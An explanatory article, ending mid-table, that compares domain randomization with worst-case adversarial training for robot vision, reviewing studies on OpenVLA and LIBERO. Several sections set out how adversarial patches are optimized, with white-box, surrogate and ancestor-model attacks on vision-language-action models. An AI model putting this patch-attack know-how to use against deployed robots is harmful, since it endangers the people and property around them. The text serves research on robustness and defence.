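# Domain randomization and worst-case adversarial training for robust robot perception

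## Robot vision, ordinary variation and targeted attacks

Domain randomization and adversarial training both alter a model's training images so that a robot acting on camera images keeps working when a scene looks unfamiliar. In domain randomization, a computer draws the alterations at random from ranges an engineer fixed in advance, such as different textures, lamp positions or stray objects on the table. In adversarial training, a search procedure looks, within a stated limit, for the alteration that most increases the model's error, and the model trains on that.

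A robot arm that picks up bowls reliably in the laboratory may start to miss them after someone changes the tablecloth. It may fail almost every time if someone puts up a sticker whose colours a computer has optimized to make it fail.

### From a camera image to an arm movement

A camera image reaches the robot's computer as a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*), which makes about 150,000 numbers with three colour values per pixel. The robot's policy is the function that turns those numbers into a movement. In some robots, one network locates an object, such as a bowl, and ordinary planning software moves the arm to it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) does the whole job in one neural network, which takes in the image and a written instruction such as "open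 the middle drawer" and outputs a motor command.

Researchers in this area usually test OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024 with about seven billion parameters. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides OpenVLA's computation into four steps. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, each mainly describing one small tile of the picture. A projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the instruction together, and an action head turns the result into a command.

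The robot command described in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) has seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation, and one for whether the gripper is open or closed. OpenVLA picks each movement value from 256 bins, much as an image classifier picks a label. But an error of one bin shifts the action by only about 0.007, which hardly affects the arm's movement. An arm usually fails only when its error is large or stays in the same direction for a while, whereas a classifier fails as soon as its top label changes.

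The second of these is easier than it sounds, because the robot works in a loop. Another team, in a paper of 2026, writes the loop in two lines (Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*):

$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

At step $t$ the policy $f$ takes the image $x_t$ and the instruction $l$ and produces the action $a_t$. The physics $\mathcal{T}$ then moves the world from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, which the next image shows. Suppose the policy estimates the bowl's position two centimetres too far left. The arm moves left, and the next image shows an arm where no training example had one, so the next estimate is likely to be worse. In the simulated tasks of the 2026 paper an attempt can last from 220 to 520 steps, so these errors have plenty of time to build up.

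The loop can also repair errors. If the next image shows the bowl to the right of the gripper, a good policy steers back toward it. The same team found one group of tasks harder to disrupt and attributed this to short, tightly constrained movements in which the robot could still correct small deviations. A sticker that stays in view hinders these corrections because it disturbs every image, so the errors have less chance to cancel out.

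### Ordinary variation and targeted attacks

Ordinary variation is any change in appearance that nobody made to harm the robot, such as a new lamp, a different tablecloth, clutter, or a bumped camera. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore et al., 2021) lists colours, illumination, camera position and orientation, and glare among the visual properties that engineers typically randomize. A few numbers, called scene parameters, can describe most of these properties.

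Such changes still lower the success rates of strong systems. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that the robot model PatchWAM completes 98.4% of the standard tasks in one simulated benchmark but only 80.2% in a version with shifted cameras, altered starting poses and similar changes.

In a targeted attack, someone selects the change because it makes the model fail. The commonest kind against robots is the adversarial patch, a visible region of the image with optimized pixels. If $M$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta$ holds the patch's pixels, the altered image is

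$$x_\delta = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch simply replaces what was there. Researchers often allow it about 5% of the image, for instance a 50-by-50 square out of 224 by 224, and they rotate and skew it during the optimization so that it still works from other angles. The 2026 team printed theirs at 18 by 18 centimetres and stood it in a real arm's workspace.

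Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, likewise separate uncertainty in the environment from perturbations that someone designs to mislead a network. The distinction depends on how the change was produced, not how it looks. A square of random noise and an optimized patch can cover the same pixels, but only the patch was found by searching for a failure. Moving a desk lamp until the robot misses is also a targeted attack.

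### The average and the worst case

The two training methods correspond to two goals. Write $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters, $y$ for the correct action and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows with the distance between the model's action and the correct one. Let $\delta$ now stand for any perturbation, whether a lamp or a patch, and $x_\delta$ for the image that results. Domain randomization aims at

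$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(x_\delta),y)\big]$$

In words: choose the parameters that make the loss smallest on average, over the training images and over perturbations drawn at random from a distribution $p$. (Muratore and colleagues state it as the largest expected reward, which is the same idea with the sign turned round.) Adversarial training aims at

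$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f_\theta(x_\delta),y)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the perturbation set, which contains every change the method allows. Adversarial training finds the change in $\Delta$ with the largest loss for each image and chooses parameters that make this loss small on average over the training images. Domain randomization also averages over training images, but for each image it uses the average loss over changes instead of the maximum. Finding the maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so in practice a procedure such as projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it.

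An example with invented numbers shows how the goals can conflict. Two models each make 100 attempts at the same task under each of ten lighting conditions. The table lists their failures.

| Lighting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead lamp | 4 | 14 |
| Cloudy daylight | 5 | 15 |
| Warm bulb | 3 | 13 |
| Cold LED | 6 | 16 |
| Desk lamp, left | 4 | 14 |
| Desk lamp, right | 5 | 15 |
| Two lamps | 4 | 14 |
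| Dim room | 5 | 15 |
| Evening light | 4 | 16 |
| Low sun into the lens | 60 | 18 |
| **Average** | **10** | **15** |
| **Worst** | **60** | **18** |

Model A is better on average, and model B is better in the worst case. Which one a buyer should choose depends on how often the sun shines into the lens. If that happens in one attempt out of ten, as in the plain average, A fails less often. Above about one attempt in five, B fails less often even on average. An attacker who controls the light can make it happen on every attempt, and then A has 60 failures to B's 18.

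The worst case is also only the worst among the conditions in the set. If the engineers had left low sun off their list, A would have done better than B on both measures (its largest figure would have been 6, against 16 for B), and nobody would have found its figure of 60 until the robot was used in low sun.

Anyone can test all ten lamps, but there are far too many possible patches to test. A 50-by-50 patch has 7,500 colour values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible patches has about 18,000 digits. Random sampling will almost never produce a particular optimized patch. Training on random patches might still help, but only by teaching the model a general habit, such as ignoring odd squares, because the model will almost certainly never have seen the attacker's patch.

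### What the attacker knows

To design a patch, an attacker needs to find out which pixel changes worsen the model's performance. The most direct way is to compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. This requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has all of them has "white-box" access. The 2024 attacks by Wang and colleagues are white-box because they compute gradients through the whole of OpenVLA. Such access is plausible, since anyone can download OpenVLA.

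Xu and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has only the two encoders that turn the image and the instruction into vectors. The attacker optimizes a patch that pushes the image's vectors far from those of the clean image and disrupts how closely they match the instruction's vectors. The attacker doesn't need the weights of the large model that processes these vectors, or to know which arm the robot has.

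In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows nothing about the deployed model's internals, but the term covers rather different situations. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who can still observe the model's outputs. Lu and colleagues optimize a patch on a surrogate model they have, then test it on models not used in the optimization. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the attacker no VLA at all, only the public vision-language model from which the developers built the target VLA. This attacker still has to know or guess the right parent model, because patches optimized on an unrelated one did little more harm than random noise.

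In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes a new attack against the defended model. Suppose a company retrains its robot on last month's patches, and those patches stop working. The robot may now disregard patches in general, or its weights may merely have changed so that the old patches no longer fit, in which case an attacker can soon find a new one by rerunning the search. The 2026 method of Wang and colleagues takes about 50 seconds per patch on a single high-end graphics processor. Only a test with newly optimized patches can distinguish the two cases, and researchers don't always make clear whether they ran one. Xu and colleagues propose both an attack and a defence, but their main text does not specify whether they re-optimized their patches against the retrained image encoder.

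### LIBERO, failure rate and the controls

Most of these experiments run on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions on a tabletop. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial tasks depend on where things are (take the bowl between the plate and the ramekin), Object tasks on which thing to take, and Goal tasks on what to do with it. Long tasks combine several steps. A common protocol is 50 attempts per task, or 500 per suite. The failure rate is the share of attempts that the robot does not finish within the step limit. At a true failure rate of 20%, chance typically shifts the measured rate by about 2 percentage points over 500 attempts and by nearly 6 over 50.

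Some papers, including the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, call the failure rate under attack the "attack success rate". In one of their real-arm tasks, the robot succeeded in 72% of attempts without the patch and 12% with it. The attack success rate is therefore 88%, although the robot failed 28% of attempts even without the patch.

Yan and colleagues write that failure rate "can also be interpreted as the attack success rate", but their main table has no clean row. One of their attacks makes the instruction vaguer ("left-most" becomes "on the left") and reaches a 50% failure rate on the Long suite. With no attack, OpenVLA fails 46% of Long attempts in the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues and 48% in the paper by Xu and colleagues, so the vaguer wording may have had almost no effect. These clean rates aren't a reliable baseline, though, because Yan and colleagues report only 33% failure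 on the same suite under one type of image noise, which is lower than both. Either the set-ups differ or chance plays a large part, with just five attempts per task.

*Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that OpenVLA fails about 25% of the time on average when faint random noise is added to the whole image, roughly the same rate as without noise. Quadrupling the noise does not raise the failure rate.

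A clean run is therefore the first control to look for. The second is a random patch, the same size as the adversarial one but filled with noise or an ordinary picture, because any patch can hide the object the robot needs to see. Its effect varies widely between papers. A random patch raises OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.5% to 28.3% in Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper, from 25% to 47% in Xu and colleagues' paper, and from 31% to 51% in Pang and colleagues' paper. Placement probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues placed the patch where it covered neither objects nor the robot, while Pang and colleagues placed theirs anywhere and found that a plain grey square did about as much damage as noise.

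*VLA-Hijack* (2026) adds a picture of a robot arm as another control, which is sensible because optimized patches often look like parts of a robot arm.

Pang and colleagues compare their attack with a random patch. With their strongest patch in view, OpenVLA fails 87% of attempts on the Long suite and 61% on Spatial. With a random patch, it fails 79% on Long and 34% on Spatial. Optimizing the patch therefore adds more failures on Spatial (about 27 points) than on Long (about 8), although the overall failure rate is higher on Long.

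## How domain randomization trains a robot to ignore appearance

Domain randomization requires an engineer to judge which parts of a scene do not matter. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) describes the method as randomizing "non-essential aspects of the training distribution". For a robot that picks up a bowl, the bowl's position and shape are essential, but the colour of the tablecloth isn't. The engineer therefore varies that colour so widely during training that the robot gains nothing by relying on it.

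### From scene parameters to a training example

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. They trained it on simulated pictures and tested it on real ones.

1. **Choose the scene parameters.** They chose the textures of the table, floor, robot and objects, the number and position of the lamps, the camera's position, angle and field of view, the image noise, and the number and shape of stray objects ("distractors").
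2. **Set a range for each.** The camera could sit anywhere in a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around a rough guess and point up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off target. A scene held between 0 and 10 distractors. Each texture was a flat colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard.
3. **Draw a setting at random.**
4. **Render the image.**
5. **Attach the correct answer.** The simulator put the object there, so its coordinates are known exactly, whatever colour the object has.
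6. **Train on the pair, then draw again.**

In symbols, let $s$ be the arrangement of the objects, $\xi$ the scene parameters and $g$ the renderer. One training step is

$$\xi\sim p,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(g(s,\xi)),\,y(s)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The image depends on both $s$ and $\xi$, but the correct answer $y$ depends only on $s$.

The network's position estimates were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average across 480 webcam images of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. A robot used the network's estimates to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter. The renderer was crude, and the training textures did not resemble anything in the laboratory.

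In *CAD2RL* (2016), Sadeghi and Levine trained a small drone only in simulated hallways with random textures, lamps and furniture, then flew it through university corridors. Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomization to Jakobi, who added random noise to simulated sensors and motors in 1995. In 1997 Jakobi proposed that people evolving robot controllers in simulation should completely randomize the parts of the simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomize the parts that do.

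### Simulators, pixel edits and redrawn recordings

A simulator gives the engineer the most control because it holds a three-dimensional scene. If a lamp moves, the shadows move with it, and the camera can go anywhere. The libraries of textures and objects have grown since 2017. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drew backgrounds from 11,000 surface textures and distractors from 731 objects.

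The engineer also has to decide how often to draw new random values. Most methods draw once per attempt and then hold the scene fixed. Muratore and colleagues explain why using a stack of cubes. If the simulator changes each cube's size at every time step, the cubes lose contact or overlap, and the stack moves although nobody touched it. Changing colours and lamps doesn't cause this problem, so a simulator can change them in every frame.

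Pixel-level augmentation changes the pixel values of an existing image, recorded or rendered, so it needs no simulator. *VLK* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a humanoid robot on rendered views from its head camera, scales brightness by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and contrast by 0.8 to 1.3, shifts the hue slightly, and adds noise and blur. These edits take almost no computation, but they usually act on the whole image at once, so they can't turn one bowl red without also changing the plate, or move a shadow.

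Generative re-rendering can recolour a single bowl in a recording. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded demonstration of a robot doing a task. A vision-language model describes the scene in words and changes one attribute of the description, such as the bowl's colour. A video generator then redraws the whole recording to match the new description, guided by the outlines of the objects and the robot in every original frame. The robot's recorded actions stay the same. Since the outlines barely change from the original, the action recorded at step 40 should still suit the redrawn frame 40. Kim and colleagues note as a limitation that the outlines can drift, so the match may not be exact.

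*RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated demonstrations. Its video model takes the simulator's depth images, which record the distance to each point in the scene, and adds realistic surfaces to them.

### Why random appearance leaves shape as the useful cue

If every training picture shows a black bowl on a pale cloth, a network can find the bowl by looking for dark pixels, without learning its shape. When the colours are chosen at random for each picture, dark pixels no longer predict where the bowl is, and a network that relies on them has a high loss on most pictures. Training therefore pushes the network toward cues that work in every picture, such as the outline of the rim.

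If this succeeds, a real photograph needs no special treatment. Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variety, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation". Jin and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{real}})\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{DR}})$$

The support of a distribution is the set of images it can produce, so the condition requires that randomized training could produce every image the robot will meet. Taken literally, this is too strong. Tobin's checkerboard scenes never looked like the real table, but the network still worked, so it must have generalized somewhat beyond its training images. The condition is also too weak, because a scene that comes up once in a million draws satisfies it, even though the network will hardly have learned that scene.

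The method also assumes that the label stays correct after randomization. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) separates visual randomization, which should not affect what the robot does, from randomization of the physics, where the robot should adjust its behaviour. Some factors are hard to classify. Raising a table by three centimetres changes both the picture and how far the arm must reach. A simulator can handle this by producing a new demonstration for each height, but the actions in a recording fit only one height.

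Colour is awkward too, once the robot takes instructions. A red bowl requires the same grasp as a black one, but if the instruction still reads "pick up the black bowl", the example is wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore have the language model rewrite the instruction whenever the colour changes. (For the same reason, strong random hue shifts can cost a robot its sense of colour.)

Even with correct labels, domain randomization does not force the network to treat all colours alike. Slaoui and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole in a simple simulated game while the background colour varied at random. Its scores differed a lot between backgrounds, as did its internal representations of the same situation. The agent had apparently learned separate behaviours for separate colours, which can happen when training minimizes only the average loss.

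### What the 2026 tests measured

Jin and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA, on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and tested it on a real two-armed robot, with no real training data for these tasks. The five tasks were ringing a bell, placing a cup, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking bowls and picking up two bottles. They tested each training recipe in 260 real attempts per task, or 520 for the cup. Some attempts used the plain base scene, and the rest changed the background, lighting, objects or amount of clutter. Object positions varied throughout. The table shows each recipe's success rate averaged over the five tasks.

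| Randomized in training | Simulated tests with unfamiliar scenes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Distractors | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Every factor helped, and the two spatial ones helped most, although their ranges were only one centimetre for the camera and three for the table. Even in the attempts with changed lighting, robots trained with random table heights succeeded about 32% of the time, compared with about 17% for robots trained with random lighting. The advantage of table height was therefore not only due to the mix of tests, in which object positions varied in all attempts and lighting in fewer than a quarter.

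Without randomization in training, the robot succeeded in only 14 of 120 attempts in the base scene, even with the background and lighting unchanged. So its main difficulty was probably using the camera image to reach accurately. A robot trained in simulation with only one table height can succeed there by memorizing a reach. Varying the height forces it to use the image instead.

Even with randomization, all 60 attempts at the hammer task failed when there was clutter on the table. This was true of every training method, including the one that included clutter.

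Jin and colleagues also compared randomizing once per attempt with randomizing at every frame. Averaged over the tasks, randomizing at every frame raised real-world success by about 6 percentage points for the camera, nearly 6 for the background and under 1 for lighting.

In Wang and colleagues' humanoid study, by contrast, lighting mattered most. The robot had to walk to a named object in a simulated copy of a laboratory.

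| Randomized in training | Walking success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera only | 48% |
| Lighting only | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

Differences between the tests help reconcile the two results. The humanoid test varied the lighting and the camera, as training had, so light was bound to account for much of the difficulty. Walking to within half a metre of a chair also requires much less precision than pressing a bell. The humanoid study therefore shows that randomization works well within the kind of variation it covers. It is weaker evidence about real rooms, although the fully trained system completed 39 of 40 real walks in the two environments on which the team had based its simulations.

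Kim and colleagues tested ReShoot on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera views, lighting, textures, layouts, sensor noise and wording of the LIBERO tasks. They trained two OpenVLA-OFT policies for the same number of steps. One used only recorded demonstrations, while redrawn demonstrations made up half of the other's training samples. Both also used ordinary pixel-level augmentation, so any gain is in addition to the effect of that augmentation. Across 2,395 attempts at altered tasks, success rose from 82.3% to 85.5%, while success on the standard tasks was about the same (96.9% and 96.5%).

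The gains were oddly uneven. Success rose by 22.5 points under changed camera views and by 12.1 under sensor noise, although the video generator altered neither on purpose. It did alter background texture, where success rose by 7 points. Success under changed lighting didn't improve, and success on reworded instructions fell. Kim and colleagues think that seeing one motion under many appearances makes the policy rely on the scene's structure, which survives a camera shift. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. A policy trained only on redrawn demonstrations reached just 64.3% success, so the recorded images still contributed a lot.

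The gain was much larger on a real arm. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations with black objects and redrew each demonstration seven times in other colours. With coloured objects, the policy trained only on the recordings failed all 40 attempts, while the policy also trained on the redrawn versions succeeded in 19. With black objects, the two performed about equally.

Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the same simulated demonstrations on eight real tasks, with ten attempts at each. Plain simulator images gave 10% success, random textures and lighting 20%, and video redrawn to look realistic 71%. For opening a fridge or a drawer, random textures gave 0%. The team attributes this to handles often having the same texture as the door, so the robot has to pick out fine detail, which coarse randomization doesn't teach.

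Realistic rendering can help, although an early study suggested that variety mattered more. Sadeghi and Levine compared networks that judge from one image where a drone can fly, testing them on 620 real corridor images. The network trained on random, unrealistic hallways beat one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a corridor in one of the test buildings. Huang and colleagues later got the best results by combining variety with realism, and Jin and colleagues found that more realistic rendering helped up to a moderate level and little beyond it. Judging free space in a corridor probably requires less visual detail than finding a handle, which may explain the difference.

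All of these tests use ordinary variation in colours, lamps, clutter, camera views or object positions. None includes an optimized patch or any other targeted attack, so high success rates on them are not evidence that a robot would withstand one.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If a factor stays fixed in training, the robot may depend on it. When Tobin and colleagues left distractors out of training, their network's error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Its error on an object standing alone rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres, so a test without clutter would have missed the problem. Too little variety within a factor also reduces accuracy, which fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lighting.

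Huang and colleagues' domain randomization baseline also did poorly when tests included something missing from its training. On four pick-and-place tasks, the robot trained with random textures and lighting succeeded in 70% of attempts on a clear table, not far below the 80% for the robot trained on realistic video. With random objects lying around, the first robot's success rate dropped to about 33%. Its training had never included clutter. The video model had added extra objects to its scenes, and the robot trained on them still succeeded in about 68% of attempts.

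Some omissions from a simulator are harder to foresee. Sadeghi and Levine's drone flew into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind the drone. Their simulator randomized wall textures and lamps, but no setting of those parameters would have produced a reflective door.

Widening every randomization range can make the task too hard to learn. In Slaoui and colleagues' pole-balancing experiments, an agent trained on an eighth of all possible background colours learned more slowly than one trained on a plain white background. An agent trained on half of all colours also ended up performing worse. In a car-racing game with every colour allowed, the randomized agent failed to learn.

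Tobin and colleagues also drew colours from the full range without this problem, perhaps because their network learned differently. It received the correct coordinates with each image, whereas Slaoui's agents learned by trial and error. An agent that learns this way collects poor training experience while it can't yet interpret its images.

Slaoui and colleagues' own remedy keeps the training scene fixed and adds a penalty to the loss:

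$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\big\lVert h_\theta(s)-h_\theta(\phi(s))\big\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is an image the agent sees, $\phi(s)$ is the same image with random new colours, $h_\theta$ is the network's internal description of an image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent learns the task on one background, and the penalty pushes it to describe the recoloured image the same way as the original. This trains the agent directly to ignore colour, whereas ordinary domain randomization only trains it to choose the right action under each colour. The agent learned both games and kept its scores across backgrounds.

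### Samples spent on easy scenes

Random sampling also produces mostly scenes from which the robot learns little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot fails only when the lamp is very low, the object is very shiny and the camera is at the edge of its range, and that each condition occurs independently in a tenth of the draws. All three then occur together in one draw in a thousand, or about 50 of 50,000 training images. Many of the other images show scenes that the network already handles, so the loss is small and the weights barely change.

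Each added parameter makes such combinations rarer. Muratore and colleagues note that the computation needed to estimate the average over scenes grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and they recommend using prior knowledge to pick a few important ones to start with.

Adding more random variety can also stop helping. Huang and colleagues took half of their simulated demonstrations and redrew each one several times. On pick-and-place, success rose from 48% with one video per demonstration to 58% with two, and a third added nothing. On the fridge and drawer tasks, a second video raised success from 0% to 65%. An engineer who suspects that the remaining failures come from rare combinations can use a search to find them, as adversarial domain randomization does.

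## How worst-case adversarial training works

At each training step, adversarial training searches for the most damaging allowed change to the input. Most versions change the pixels directly, so they need neither a simulator nor a list of scene parameters.

### The inner search and the outer update

In the min-max goal of adversarial training, an inner search finds the perturbation and an outer step updates the model's weights. Statisticians have studied worst-case goals of this kind since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that a fairly simple loop pursues the goal well enough to train deep networks:

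1. Take a batch of training images with their correct answers.
2. Add a random perturbation to each image, within the perturbation set.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and undo any part of the move that leaves the perturbation set. Repeat this several times.
4. Hold the altered images fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on them.
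5. Take the next batch and search afresh, because the model has changed.

Step 3 is projected gradient descent (PGD). In symbols,

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_\Delta\Big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^t),y\big)\Big)$$

The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ then moves the result to the nearest point in the perturbation set. When the set contains faint changes to the whole image, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, and the projection clips larger changes to that limit. The search is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself.

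Step 4 updates the weights as if the worst image were fixed, although it would change with the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum, a small step that lowers the loss on the worst image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in their experiments.

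### One step on a three-pixel detector

In this invented example, a detector takes three grey pixels as input, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It computes the score $s=w\cdot x+b$, with weights $w=(1,-2,3)$ and constant $b=-0.5$, and reports a bowl if the score is above zero. For the image $x=(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.3)$, which shows a bowl, the score is $0.5-0.8+0.9-0.5=0.1$, so the detector is right by a small margin.

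For an image with a bowl, a common loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which falls as the score rises. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is $-0.475\,w=(-0.475,\ 0.95,\ -1.425)$. The search follows these signs, so it darkens pixels 1 and 3 and brightens pixel 2. With a step of $\alpha=0.04$ and a limit of $\epsilon=0.1$, the search goes as follows.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
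| Original image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After step 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| After step 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.22 | −0.38 |
| Step 3, before projection | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.62 |
| Step 3, after projection | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.50 |

One step is enough to make the detector miss the bowl. The third step would move each pixel 0.12 away from its original value, so the projection reduces that difference to 0.10.

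For a linear detector like this one, the lowest score the search can reach is the original score minus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here $0.1-0.1\times 6=-0.5$. Faint changes can do so much harm because this sum can be large. If each of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224-by-224 colour image had a weight of only 0.01, changing every value by 8 levels out of 255 could still move the score by about 47. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so the search needs several steps.

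Now the outer update. With a step size of 0.8, gradient descent on the altered image adds about half of that image to the weights and about 0.5 to the constant. The new weights are roughly $(1.20,\,-1.75,\,3.10)$, and the constant is about 0. The original image now scores 0.83, and a fresh search with the same limit can lower this only to 0.22, so the detector still finds the bowl. (Part of the gain comes from raising the constant, which raises every score. In real training, images without a bowl would push the other way.)

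### Whole-image results and a term for clean images

Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. During training, the search for adversarial examples took seven steps and could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The trained network then classified 45.8% of photographs correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with full access to its weights. On unaltered photographs it scored 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Small networks sometimes learned nothing useful from adversarial training and gave every image the same label.

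This loop uses no unaltered images, so nothing in the loss directly rewards clean performance. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two aims in a variant called TRADES. For ordinary labelled images, the loss as written in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) comes down to

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

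Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes the largest change in the model's output that a perturbation can cause, whether or not the original answer was right, and PGD searches for that perturbation. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to robustness. Slaoui and colleagues' penalty for recoloured game images is similar, but it draws the new colours at random, whereas TRADES searches for the worst change.

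### Searching for a patch and its place

For an adversarial patch, the inner search has to choose both the colours $\delta$ and the mask $M$, which marks the patch's position:

$$\max_{\delta,\,M}\ L\big(f_\theta((1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta),\,y\big)$$

PGD can still find the patch's colours, and the projection only has to keep them between black and white. It can't find the patch's position this way, because the mask moves in whole-pixel steps and so has no gradient to follow. Training methods therefore search for the position by trying different ones.

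Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, slide a plain grey rectangle over the image, keep the position with the highest loss, and then optimize the colours there. To save time, they can try only the few positions where the gradient is largest. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, move the patch while optimizing its colours. After each colour step, they try moving it two pixels up, down, left and right, and make the move that raises the loss most, if any does.

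A search can also draw the viewing angle at random instead of optimizing it. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on stop signs that optimizes a single sticker to work well on average over random rotations, sizes and viewing conditions. This search is worst-case in the sticker's colours but random in the angles. Training can also draw the angles at random.

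### Why faint changes need not prepare a model for patches

A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when a few pixels change completely, because neither perturbation set contains the other. For example, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can fool the retrained three-pixel detector, but an attacker who is free to set one pixel to any value can. Turning pixel 1 black lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.23, and the detector still finds the bowl. Turning pixel 3 black lowers it to −0.10 and turning pixel 2 white lowers it to −0.22, so the detector misses the bowl in both cases. Pixel 2 is the attacker's best choice, although pixel 3 has the largest weight, because pixel 2 has more room to change.

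Wu and colleagues measured the same effect in real networks. They trained a face recognizer for ten people and a traffic-sign classifier against faint whole-image perturbations, then attacked each trained model with full access to its weights. The first attack optimized the colours of a glasses frame covering about 6.5% of the picture. The most robust face model identified fewer than 40% of the attacked faces, and its accuracy on unaltered images was below 70%. The second attack optimized the colours of stickers on stop signs, and the best model recognized fewer than half of the signs.

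Whole-image training did work against the kind of attack it used, faint changes to the whole image. Under such an attack, with a limit of 8 levels, one of the face models trained this way kept 74% accuracy, while an ordinarily trained model got every face wrong.

Training on optimized rectangles did far better. The sign classifier recognized over 90% of the attacked stop signs, although the stickers were not rectangles of the training size. The test used only 40 signs, and the stickers and glasses were added digitally. A printed sticker loses some of its effect in the camera, so the digital test was probably harder than a physical one.

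### Patch training on classifiers and detectors

Rao and colleagues compared training patches on small classifiers for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset. Each patch covered about 6% of the image and stayed out of the centre so that it never hid the object. To test each trained model adaptively, they optimized new patches and their positions against it. For each image they counted the worst result from 33 attempts. The table shows the share of images each model got wrong.

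| Patches in training | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% |
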